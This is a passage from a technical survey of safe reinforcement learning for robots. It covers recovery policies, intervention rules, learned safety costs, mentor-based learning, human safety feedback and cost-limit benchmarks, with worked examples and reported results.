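The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five other safe methods, four of which used the same pre-trained critic. The score was the number of successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated settings, and 3 times higher on a physical da Vinci surgical robot. The robot had to use images from an overhead camera to guide its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles.

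The score can favor an overly cautious agent. One with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 101/11, or about 9.2, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. Excess caution mostly doesn't explain Recovery RL's scores, because it had at least as many successes as the next best method in all but one of the simulated settings. Evidence that a learned critic can reduce violations during training on hardware is rarer. The physical test provides some, though with only three runs per method on one task.

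In most of the tasks, when a violation occurred, the critic had already raised the alarm and the recovery policy was in control but could not prevent the failure. At the ledge, this happens if the handover comes when the robot is already on the lip, or if the robot slides after braking at "near". In simulated block extraction, where the robot had to remove one block without toppling others, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements did much better than one that only used the critic's estimates to choose each action. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the alarm could summon a person.

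### Learning to do without the backup

With relabelling, the task policy learns what happens when the recovery policy is present, so it may come to depend on the recovery policy. If "advance" at the ledge always results in a safe stop, the agent has no reason to learn to brake. If the recovery policy were removed after training, the robot would go over the ledge.

Wagener and colleagues designed their method, SAILR, to avoid this dependence. When SAILR intervenes, a backup policy takes control of the robot, which carries on safely, but the learning algorithm treats the episode as having ended with a reward of −1. The task policy therefore learns to avoid interventions. This resembles the early termination of Sun and colleagues, except that the episode ends before the failure.

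SAILR also decides differently when to intervene. It compares the proposed action with what the backup policy would do in the same state, and intervenes if

risk(proposed action) − risk(backup action) > τ

where τ is a small tolerance and each risk assumes that the backup policy acts from the next step on. At the ledge, with braking as the backup policy and γ = 0.9, the two kinds of rule behave as follows:

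| Position and action | Predicted risk | Refuse if the risk exceeds 0.15 | Intervene if the risk exceeds braking's by more than 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, advance | 0.146 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Near, advance | 0.81 | Refused | Overridden |
| Near, brake | 0.162 | Refused | Allowed |
| On the lip, either action | 0.9 | Refused | Allowed |

The comparison always leaves at least one action available, because the least risky action cannot be riskier than the backup policy's action. On the lip, where that policy is useless, the rule stops intervening.

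This property affects what the agent learns. Suppose that advancing from "far" earns a reward of 1, and that every refusal ends the training episode with −1. Under the fixed threshold, the agent can advance to "near", where either action ends the episode. It earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is more than the 0 it gets for stopping at "far", so it learns to go to "near". Braking and advancing there both give −1, so it never learns which is right. Under SAILR's rule, only advancing is penalized at "near". Because rewards in this setting are never negative, the agent has no losses to avoid by ending an episode early, so any negative penalty is enough to make the best policy avoid intervention.

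Wagener and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal policy for the modified problem is almost as safe as the backup policy, even after the designer removes the intervention. The tolerance τ has to be very small because it can add up over time. It adds τ/(1 − γ) to the bound on the probability of failure, so with γ = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.01 adds 1, which makes the bound useless. The agent loses reward if the best policy would itself have triggered interventions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an intervention probability of 1 per cent along the best policy's path lowers the guaranteed return by at most 2, out of a possible 100.

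Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot that follows a circle and a simulated running robot that has to keep part of its body within a height range. SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than three constrained reinforcement learning methods. On the running robot, a simple intervention rule based on the predicted height after the next step allowed no violations during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. They think the rule sometimes left no permitted action. Policies trained with a rule based on planning several steps ahead stayed safe after the rule was removed.

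These experiments give the agent a lot of help. The backup policy for the point robot simply slows it down, and the risk estimates use the distance to the unsafe region instead of only a failure label. SAILR needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, but does not explain how a designer would obtain one for an unfamiliar machine.

### Learning from another controller's actions

When a second controller acts during training, some of the recorded actions do not come from the policy being trained. Recovery RL can handle this because it learns from stored experience, whatever policy produced it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for walking robots, instead learns from fresh episodes. It makes an action more likely when the results that follow are better than expected, and this calculation assumes that the policy chose the action.

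Suppose the policy has an even chance of stepping left or right, and each step leads to a result of 10. A left step changes the policy's preference for left by +0.5 × 10 = +5, and a right step changes it by −5. On average the changes cancel, as they should, because neither step is better. Now suppose a recovery controller acts in this state and always steps left. Every episode adds 5, so the policy learns to prefer left even though it is no better. If recoveries tend to end badly, with a result of −10, the policy learns to avoid left even if stepping right would have been worse.

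One common correction multiplies each change by the policy's probability of the action divided by the controller's. Many recovery controllers always give the same command in the same state, though, so over continuous commands they have no probability density to divide by. *SafeExplorer* describes a simpler correction, which is to leave those steps out. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices inside a safe region, the controller's choices outside it, and the world's responses. Only the first group depends on the policy's parameters, so the correct direction for improving them is

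E[(sum of ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) over steps inside the safe region) × total reward of the episode]

Here ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in the parameters that makes action a_t more likely. If the controller takes the last four steps of a ten-step episode, the update covers only the first six choices. The total reward still counts all ten steps, so a choice that led the robot out of the safe region is penalized for what followed.

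The masked update improves the policy's performance with the controller in place, which may differ from its performance without the controller. The full method therefore also expands the safe region during training, so the policy has to handle more by itself. It calculates the value of a successful recovery directly from the number of steps it took, and it trains the policy to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

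The researchers trained three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which runs in a flat plane, the four-legged Ant, and Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. Each result is an average over ten runs:

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if falls while training the recovery controller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
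| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The final reward matched or exceeded PPO's on all three. The last column is the fairer comparison for a single training run, although the advantage grows if several runs can share a recovery controller.

PPO had no recovery controller, so the table doesn't show how much the masking contributed. A version with the same controller but no masking fell 11, 5.2 and 3.4 times as often as the full method, though it also lacked the other additions, which clearly matter. Masking with an ordinary critic produced the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. On Ant, where 8.7 per cent of recoveries ended in a fall, every variant without selective imitation reached the target reward in at most two of ten runs.

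A recovery controller can increase the number of falls. On Ant, a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO fell about 52,000 times, more than PPO alone. On another simulated walker, poor recovery controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO and kept the agent from learning the task. The researchers recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before using it in training.

In SafeExplorer, the designer, not a network that predicts harm, determines when to hand over control by defining a safe region based on the height and tilt of the robot's body. The designer also trains the recovery controller beforehand to stand upright. The large reduction in falls is therefore evidence for combining a hand-written limit with a good recovery controller, but it does not show whether a learned safety cost could set that limit as well as the designer did.

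## Must something fail before the safety cost can be learned?

Safety critics learn from failures, so sceptics conclude that a learned safety cost cannot prevent the first failure, which may be the one that matters most on a car or a surgical robot. Defenders reply that the failures can happen where they do no harm, as in a simulator, or that people can describe failures without their having to happen. Who is right depends largely on what the agent knows, or whom it can ask, before it starts.

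### Heaven or hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the sceptics' argument to a choice between two actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can't tell which is which, and it can't try both because neither choice is reversible. Suppose its rule picks the left action with probability 0.7. If left is the bad action, the agent ends up with low reward 70 per cent of the time, and no rule can bring the worst-case chance of this below 50 per cent.

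Plaut and colleagues group solutions to this problem by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. Most learning theory assumes recoverable errors, for example because the agent returns to the start after each episode. A less obvious form of this assumption is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state. An agent that has already failed permanently then counts as a success, since all its remaining actions are equally good.

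### The price of knowing nothing

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) study an agent that restarts after each episode but knows neither the cost of any state nor a single safe action. They point out that such an agent cannot achieve zero violations, so they ask how small the total violation can be. Each state has a cost between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if that cost exceeds a threshold τ. The agent receives a noisy reading of a state's cost when it arrives there. The total violation is the sum of max(cost − τ, 0) over every step of training, so a safe step can't offset an unsafe one.

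The SUCBVI algorithm starts by treating every state as safe. Before each new episode, it marks the states whose cost very probably exceeds the threshold. It then works backwards, marking any state where every action has at some point led to a marked state. In unmarked states, the agent may take only actions that have never led to a marked one.

Suppose the failure label at the ledge has no noise and a reward draws the robot forward. After the first fall, the program has learned that one action on the lip leads to a fall, but it still treats the other as safe. It marks the lip as unsafe only after a second fall. If the robot has not yet slid while braking at "near", the program also treats braking there as safe until a slide causes a third fall. The robot therefore falls two or three times and then always brakes at "far". Because the constraint allows no risk, a one-in-five chance of sliding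 rules out "near" altogether.

For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, Xiong and colleagues prove that the total violation grows no faster than √(ST) + S²AH², leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(ST) in the worst case. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the limit becomes

S / gap + S²AH²

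which doesn't depend on T. With a failure label and τ = 0, the gap is 1, so the agent fails only a limited number of times however long it trains.

The limit is guaranteed, but it can be very large. For the ledge, with four states, two actions and four steps, the formula gives 516, although the robot needs at most three falls. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, it gives about 100 million. The proof also assumes that at least one policy is completely safe from the starting state, and that the agent can list the states and visit them repeatedly.

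*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) allows infinitely many states by describing each state and action with a set of features. It assumes that every state has at least one safe action, although the agent doesn't know which. Under this assumption, which the lip breaks, total violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and the paper proves that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly.

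Wei and colleagues' algorithm explores aggressively at first. They argue that an agent with no known safe actions should quickly try actions that look unsafe, because what it learns makes most of the later episodes safer. The algorithm's penalty on estimated violations grows at least as fast as the episode count, so by episode 1,000 an estimated violation of 0.01 reduces the agent's reward by about 10 units or more. Taking the most risk early is sensible in a simulator, but the owner of a single expensive robot would want the most caution at the beginning.

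### Starting from somewhere safe

Some methods can keep an agent safe throughout training with high probability, but Wei and colleagues note that these methods start with more knowledge. One needs a known safe action for every state, and another needs a known set of moves that are all safe. Both also assume that the cost is a linear function of known features, so the agent can use measurements from one place to learn something about the cost elsewhere.

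If the designer knows how fast the safety cost can rise, the agent can cautiously expand the region it knows to be safe. Suppose a robot arm presses on a part that will break if the force rises by more than 6 newtons. If the force rises by at most 2 newtons per millimetre, the arm can safely move up to 3 millimetres. It moves 2 and finds that the force has risen by only 1 newton. That leaves 5 newtons, so it can safely move another 2.5 millimetres. By repeating this, the arm can map out the safe region without breaking the part.

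The method depends on the designer's figure. If the part stiffens and the force rises by 5 newtons per millimetre, the first 3-millimetre movement exceeds the limit by 9 newtons. The arm also has to measure the margin. A failure label doesn't provide this, so at the ledge there is no trend to extrapolate. The robot must also be able to retreat, because it could advance to "near" after a good reading and then have no certain way to stop.

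With cautious expansion, an agent can therefore sometimes learn the safety cost before anything fails. This works best where a sensor measures how close the system is to danger and the physics is well understood, but in those conditions a designer could also write a good termination rule.

### Asking before acting

An agent without such knowledge may be able to ask someone who has it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers, so nothing has to fail for it to learn. The aim is to survive almost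 as reliably as the mentor while asking on an ever smaller share of steps.

The agent can reuse an answer because the mentor's action in one situation is assumed to be nearly as safe in a similar one. Under this assumption, called local generalization, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this is not enough in general. Their counterexample divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With L = 1, 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but together they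 reduce the chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have survived. As T grows, any agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, if the mentor's rule is "brake when the ledge is closer than x metres", the agent has to learn only x, and it can do so if the situations it meets are spread out rather than chosen to fool it. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It normally takes the action given by a policy drawn according to these weights, but it asks the mentor if no earlier answer recommending that action came from a similar enough situation. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm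 from each one.

If n numbers describe a situation, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chance of survival over T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. With a million steps and n = 1, these expressions give a gap of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, or one step in ten. With n = 10, they give a gap of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the mentor would have to answer on 72 per cent of the steps, which is little better than operating the robot directly. A robot with cameras would need many more than ten numbers to describe its situation. The result shows that safe learning without failures is possible in principle, but at these rates it is impractical.

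In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that never get a reset and whose actions change what they face later. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero.

The agent's safety then depends on how it measures similarity. It needs only a way to compute the distance to the nearest situation in which the mentor gave advice, not a full description of what makes situations alike. But if a wet floor counts as close to a dry one, the agent will reuse the mentor's advice for the dry floor and slide over the ledge. The mentor also has to be safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without a mentor who is almost always safe.

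An agent can also ask for help too late to prevent a failure. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as one where an object has fallen off the table. The agent asks for help once it has entered such a state. This reduces the need for a person to watch, but the request comes after the object has fallen.

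### Moving the failures elsewhere

Methods that learn a safety cost usually gather examples of failure before the robot starts the new task. SQRL trains its critic on failures during a pre-training phase, and Recovery RL starts from recorded violations. A critic trained on such recordings can estimate the risk of the robot's first action on the new task before the robot takes it.

The recordings can come from deliberate failures. The instructor in Hilleli and El-Yaniv's racing game drove off the road on purpose, and a person can guide a real robot arm into failures in a controlled way.

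A failure recorded elsewhere is useful only if the same thing would happen where the robot operates. Suppose all the recordings show a dry floor, where braking at "near" fails one time in five. If the designer sets the risk threshold at 0.3, the filter allows the robot to brake there. On the wet floor, braking fails half the time, but the critic can't learn this unless somebody records failures on wet floors too or the robot itself falls on one.

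Moving failures to a simulator or an earlier machine is still worthwhile when they do less harm there. A thousand simulated falls may use only some computing time, while one real fall may break a motor. Sceptics are right that something still has to fail, but this is a strong objection only where no simulator is accurate enough and no earlier machine resembles the new one.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

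Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose showing people predicted failures instead of real ones. Their method, ReQueST, records an agent acting at random and uses the recordings to learn a model of which situations an episode can start in and how each action changes them. It then uses the model to compose imaginary episodes. A user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of networks learns to predict the labels.

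ReQueST composes these episodes with four different aims:

- to find steps on which the networks disagree, because a label there is most likely to change their predictions
- to find behaviour that the networks rate highly, in case they are wrong
- to find behaviour that they rate as terrible, because ordinary episodes contain few examples of danger
- to find behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled

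For each aim, the program searches for the episode that maximises

usefulness for that aim + λ × log(probability of the episode under the model)

If λ is 0, the program may produce episodes that make no sense to the user. If λ is very large, it produces only ordinary behaviour, so the user never sees the rare dangers.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the trained networks recognised 100 per cent of the unsafe states, and the agent that used them never entered one. The comparison methods did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75 per cent. The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how well people judge imaginary episodes.

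With ReQueST, a person can label a picture of a broken robot as unsafe without any robot having broken, so the defenders have a good answer about what counts as unsafe. The learned model must also predict what leads to the breakage, and it needs data for that. An agent that collects the data by acting at random in the training environment may well enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues note that safe demonstrations by an expert could in principle replace the random behaviour. But if every demonstration at the ledge stops at "far", the model has no evidence about how the robot slides at "near", and its imaginary episodes there are guesses.

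### Blaming a single step

People can also judge real episodes after they end. Unlike an overseer, a reviewer doesn't have to react within a fraction of a second, and may need to give only one verdict on a whole episode. The program then has to work out which of several hundred steps made the episode unsafe.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The program divides an episode into segments. The evaluator watches the episode and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A segment can be a single step or the entire episode.

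The natural approach is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these to get the probability for the segment. This fails for long segments. If the network initially gives each step a 0.9 probability of being safe, the product over 500 steps is about 10⁻²³, and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state and action approaches

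appearances in safe segments / all appearances

The cost model charges 1 if this share is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

At the ledge, take 100 whole-episode labels from a robot that always advances from "far" and then, at "near", advances half the time and brakes half the time. On average it falls in 60 episodes:

| State and action | Safe episodes | Unsafe episodes | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
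| Far, advance | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| Near, advance | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Near, brake | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| On the lip, either action | 0 | 60 | 1 |

The lip is not an unsafe state in itself, but the cost model assigns it a cost because a fall always follows. Labelling whole episodes thus gives the cost model some of the foresight that a critic normally provides. The model also assigns a cost to advancing from "far", even though most of the falls that followed happened because the robot advanced again at "near". If the robot learns to brake at "near", about 80 of the next 100 episodes will be safe. Advancing from "far" will then have been safe in 120 of 200 episodes, and its cost will disappear.

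But the robot may never collect those episodes, because the cost discourages it from leaving "far". Chirra and colleagues suspect that this kind of loop made their agent overly cautious when they kept only a small amount of past feedback. When the cost of a state is underestimated, the agent visits that state and receives new labels that correct the estimate, but it has to do something unsafe to get them.

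The advantage of the overestimate is that a policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost also does so under the true one. This holds because every segment containing a truly unsafe state is unsafe, so an ideal classifier never labels that state safe. The proof assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and that the labelled data cover every state and action.

To save labels, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes with enough states unlike those already labelled. On 11 benchmark tasks, the evaluator saw between about 650 and 7,900 episodes, but the number of labels per episode varied widely. In one circling task, about 890 episodes needed one label each. In a task with small obstacles, the program requested a label for every step, so 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps required almost 8 million labels. At one second per label, that is 91 days of nonstop work. A script that knew the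 true cost supplied all the labels, so nobody has shown that people would label this consistently.

The researchers report that RLSF came within about 80 per cent of the performance of the best run trained with the true cost on 7 of the 11 tasks. They also trained a second simulated robot, with a different body, using the cost model learned from the first and no new labels. On the circling task, the second robot earned a return of 2.00 and violated the constraint on 0.18 per cent of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63 per cent when trained with the true cost. Safety labels collected on one robot can therefore help train another, although the second robot still has to learn how its own movements lead to harm.

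### When the limit is unknown too

RLSF needs to know the cost budget. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assume that the reviewer says only whether an episode, or part of one, was acceptable, and that the program knows neither the cost of a step nor how much is too much. Their method, TraCeS, reads the episode from the beginning and estimates after every step the probability that everything so far is acceptable. The score of a step is

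probability after the step / probability before it

Suppose the estimate goes from 0.96 to 0.96 to 0.48. The step that left it unchanged scores 1 and gets no blame, while the step that halved it scores 0.5. Multiplying all the scores gives the probability for the whole episode. TraCeS assumes that this probability never rises, so that later good behaviour cannot make up for an earlier violation.

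To use the scores in a CMDP, the program takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the designer wants at least 90 per cent of episodes to be acceptable, the logarithms must add up to at least log 0.9, or about −0.105, on average. The step that halved the probability contributes −0.69, more than six times that limit.

Low and Kumar tested both methods with a true budget of 25 violations per episode. These are the results for four of their tasks, averaged over eight runs:

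| Task | Trained with true cost: reward / cost | RLSF: reward / cost / labelled episodes | TraCeS: reward / cost / labelled episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 / 3,244 | 43.2 / 16.2 / 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 / 7,479 | 17.4 / 11.3 / 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 / 4,349 | 2,373 / 22.4 / 2,749 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 / 15,227 | 2,211 / 24.1 / 5,735 |

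TraCeS stayed within the budget on average in all 12 tasks, without being given the budget. Its reward was usually somewhat lower than that of the agent trained with the true cost. RLSF used far more labelled episodes on Walker2d than the roughly 4,200 reported in its own paper, so the number of labelled episodes depends heavily on the experimental set-up.

The estimated cost doesn't always match where the harm was done. It typically peaks around the moment when the running total reaches the limit of 25, because the verdict changes there from acceptable to unacceptable. The estimate assigns most of the cost to the violation that breaks the limit, though that violation is no worse than the ones before it. This is adequate for keeping an agent within a budget, but it would give a distorted picture to an engineer who wants to know which movements do the damage.

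Both methods are meant to replace the hand-written cost function with human judgement, although here too a script supplied the labels. Neither prevents the first failure, because a reviewer can judge an episode unacceptable only after it has happened. Before training its agents, TraCeS also learned from existing recordings until its predictions were about 95 per cent accurate, and it could learn what is unacceptable only if some of those recordings showed unacceptable behaviour.

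### Counting every failure

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test each method on a task that none of its training data covers and record when the agent first fails. They would also need to count every earlier failure, whether in simulation, in recordings or on previous tasks, and list the simulated and physical ones separately. Each agent would have to reach a minimum reward, because it could otherwise avoid failure by standing still.

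On the simulated Ant, counting the falls from training SafeExplorer's recovery controller reduced its advantage over PPO from 43-fold to twofold, which implies about 18,000 falls during that training. If ten similar tasks could share the controller without retraining, total falls, including those from training the controller, would be about 14 times lower than PPO's. The benefit of training the controller first therefore depends on how many new tasks can reuse it, which comparisons on a single task can't measure.

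The experiment would also need many tasks. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of failing early on each new task would still get through 29 tasks without an early failure about 5 per cent of the time.

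## Does a cost limit keep the agent out of unsafe states while it trains?

Researchers may call an agent safe because its final policy stays within the cost budget on average, because that policy never enters an unsafe state, or because the agent never entered one during training. A cost limit directly addresses only the first of these. A policy that incurs no cost in half its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half still meets a budget of 25, and an agent that now behaves perfectly may have crashed thousands of times while learning.

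It is also hard to test a claim that an agent never violates a safety limit. A policy that violates the limit in 26 per cent of episodes still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing ten evaluation episodes without a violation.

### What a budget of 25 allows

Much of the evidence comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that extends Safety Gym. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a software package for safe reinforcement learning and reports its results on 14 of these tasks. In eight, a small mobile robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In the other six, a simulated body has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. An unsafe step normally adds a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 25 per episode.

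Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so the budget allows unsafe behaviour on 2.5 per cent of the steps in a full-length episode. Training lasts 10 million steps, or 10,000 full-length episodes. An agent that used its whole budget in every episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps.

These are the average costs of the trained policies on five of the tasks, with the spread over repeated evaluations. TRPO is a standard algorithm with no cost limit, two of the others are Lagrangian methods, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) adds a cost constraint to each TRPO update:

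| Task | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 933 ± 41 | 19.5 ± 20.2 | 12.1 ± 6.6 | 14.1 ± 3.4 |
| Point robot, goals (level 1) | 45.9 ± 11.3 | 23.0 ± 8.5 | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 28.8 ± 7.8 |
| Car, goals (level 1) | 55.6 ± 12.7 | 26.8 ± 5.6 | 21.7 ± 32.1 | 43.3 ± 14.4 |
| Point robot, buttons (level 1) | 134.4 ± 22.1 | 31.2 ± 20.6 | 20.8 ± 35.8 | 40.0 ± 4.5 |
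| Car, buttons (level 2) | 316.4 ± 35.3 | 20.4 ± 13.7 | 47.9 ± 103.3 | 48.6 ± 29.3 |

A cost limit makes a large difference, but the trained policies often exceed it. CPO's average cost was above the limit of 25 on all eight goal and button tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian's on six and PPO-Lagrangian's on five. Some of these averages were only slightly over (25.1 in one case), while others were nearly double the limit or more.

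The spread in cost matters as much as the average. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the car's button task was 47.9 ± 103.3. Since costs cannot be negative, that result must combine many low costs with a few very high ones, so a designer who trains a single policy this way could get a safe one or a very unsafe one.

Adding safety constraints also reduced reward. On the point robot's button task, TRPO earned an average reward of 30.6, TRPO-Lagrangian 6.9 and CPO 4.0. TRPO with early termination, a simpler method, earned 9.5 on that task. On the Ant task it earned 3,053, about the same as TRPO-Lagrangian (3,042) and CPO (3,099).

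However, Ji and colleagues note that some early-termination methods have an average cost of exactly 25.00 because the rule stops an episode when it has used up its budget of 25. No episode can cost more than that, so the average can be 25.00 only if practically every episode reached the limit. Without the rule, the policy might have gone on to a cost of 300, so the score doesn't show that the agent learned to stay within the budget. In the theory of early termination, the best policy never triggers the rule, so these agents had not found that policy.

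### What the final score leaves out

Two agents can finish training with the same cost even if one incurred far more cost along the way. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore reports the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. On a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian's final policy had an average cost of 15.1, well below the cost limit of 25. Its cost rate was 0.17, so the robot was speeding on about 1.7 million of its 10 million training steps.

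An agent that finishes training with a cost of zero may still have violated the constraint many times along the way. In Circle2D, a small test that Eckel and colleagues designed, the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. The best permitted position is at the end of a corridor on the far side, and some levels add dead ends where the agent may stop early. On one of these levels, a version of soft actor-critic finished with no violations, but it had violated the constraint on about 110,000 of its million training steps.

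Scores also vary between laboratories. On the point robot's first goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 18.5 at a cost of 23.0 in the OmniSafe results, but −1.6 at a cost of 27.1 in those of Eckel and colleagues, who used the same cost limit and number of training steps. Eckel and colleagues averaged only three runs per method, so a small difference between two algorithms on this benchmark is weak evidence that one is better.

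### One long violation or many short ones

A total cost does not show whether an agent crosses the boundary briefly or stays beyond it. Suppose two agents each spend 10 of 50 steps inside the forbidden circle. The first stays for up to eight steps at a time, and the second never stays for more than three. Eckel and colleagues argue that the second agent explores more usefully because it gathers data about where the boundary lies. They also argue that a long violation is usually more harmful than a few brief ones.

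Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and divides it by the episode's length. The two agents score 0.16 and 0.06. The program keeps the highest score in each batch of episodes and averages these highs over a third of training, so early and late exploration get separate scores. In the experiments, it averages only the worst tenth of the batches.

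On the hardest Circle2D level, CPO and a risk-averse version of soft actor-critic had the same cost rate, 0.11, but CPO's unsafe steps came in shorter runs. In the last third of training, its EMCC was 0.20 and the other method's was 0.50, which correspond to runs of about 10 and 25 unsafe steps. After training, however, CPO's policy had an average cost of 8.3, over the budget of 5, while the risk-averse policy's was 0.01.

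Dividing by episode length also corrects for episodes that end early. A hopping robot that speeds for 17 steps and falls after 20 has a cost of 17. A robot that hops for 1,000 steps and speeds for 100 of them has a cost of 100, although it speeds for 10% of its steps rather than 85%. In the first third of training on the hopping task, TRPO-Lagrangian had shorter episodes and lower costs than one of the soft actor-critic methods, but a higher EMCC (0.85 against 0.76).

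EMCC can be misleading when read alone. On three Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. Every crossing breaks the budget, but it takes only 9 of 50 steps, so the EMCC is about 0.18, the lowest of any method late in training. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. Batch size also skews the comparison. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected at least ten episodes per batch, while the soft actor-critic methods collected one. The worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode, so the larger batches tend to raise EMCC for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

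Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones also depends on the harm. One long overload is worse for a motor that overheats, but ten brief contacts may break more glasses than a single long contact.

### Why a zero budget does not give zero violations

A cost limit of zero permits no violations, but CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both failed to meet it when He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested them in Safety Gym for *AutoCost*, even after training had settled. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost did fall to about 0.5. They found that the methods oscillate around the limit, and because cost cannot be negative, oscillation around zero keeps the average above it.

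CPO's update rule gives one reason for such errors. At each update, the program looks for the policy that promises the most reward among those close to the present one that satisfy

present cost + (average predicted change in cost) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies any error in the predicted change by 100. Underestimating the change by 0.01 therefore lets the total cost exceed the budget by 1. That hardly matters when the budget is 25, but a budget of zero is meant to prevent any cost at all.

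He et al. then tried negative budgets, which no policy can meet. CPO reached zero violations with a budget of −1, but its reward dropped sharply because it now used every update to reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a budget of zero.

They concluded that the shape of the cost was the cause. A cost of 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside gives the same score to a robot that skims the edge and one that keeps well away. Once violations are rare, most batches contain no cost, so they provide almost no information about how to eliminate the remaining violations.

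A denser cost can charge the robot for approaching a hazard:

cost = max(previous distance − present distance, 0)

The cost is 0.2 when the robot moves from 1 metre to 0.8 metres from a hazard, and zero when it moves away. With this cost, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory reward. CPO reached zero violations quickly but performed the task badly. Both methods failed without the "max". Moving away then has a negative cost that cancels the cost of approaching, so a robot that starts 1 metre from a hazard, drives through it and stops 1 metre beyond has a total cost of zero.

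AutoCost automatically searches for a better cost function. A network with 41 parameters takes hazard sensor readings as input and outputs an extra cost, which AutoCost adds to the original one. It starts with 50 random networks. For each network, it trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent and measures how often the trained policies violate the original constraint. It keeps the tenth of the networks with the fewest violations, randomly changes their parameters to produce the next generation, and repeats. If more than a tenth have zero violations, it keeps the ones among them with the highest reward.

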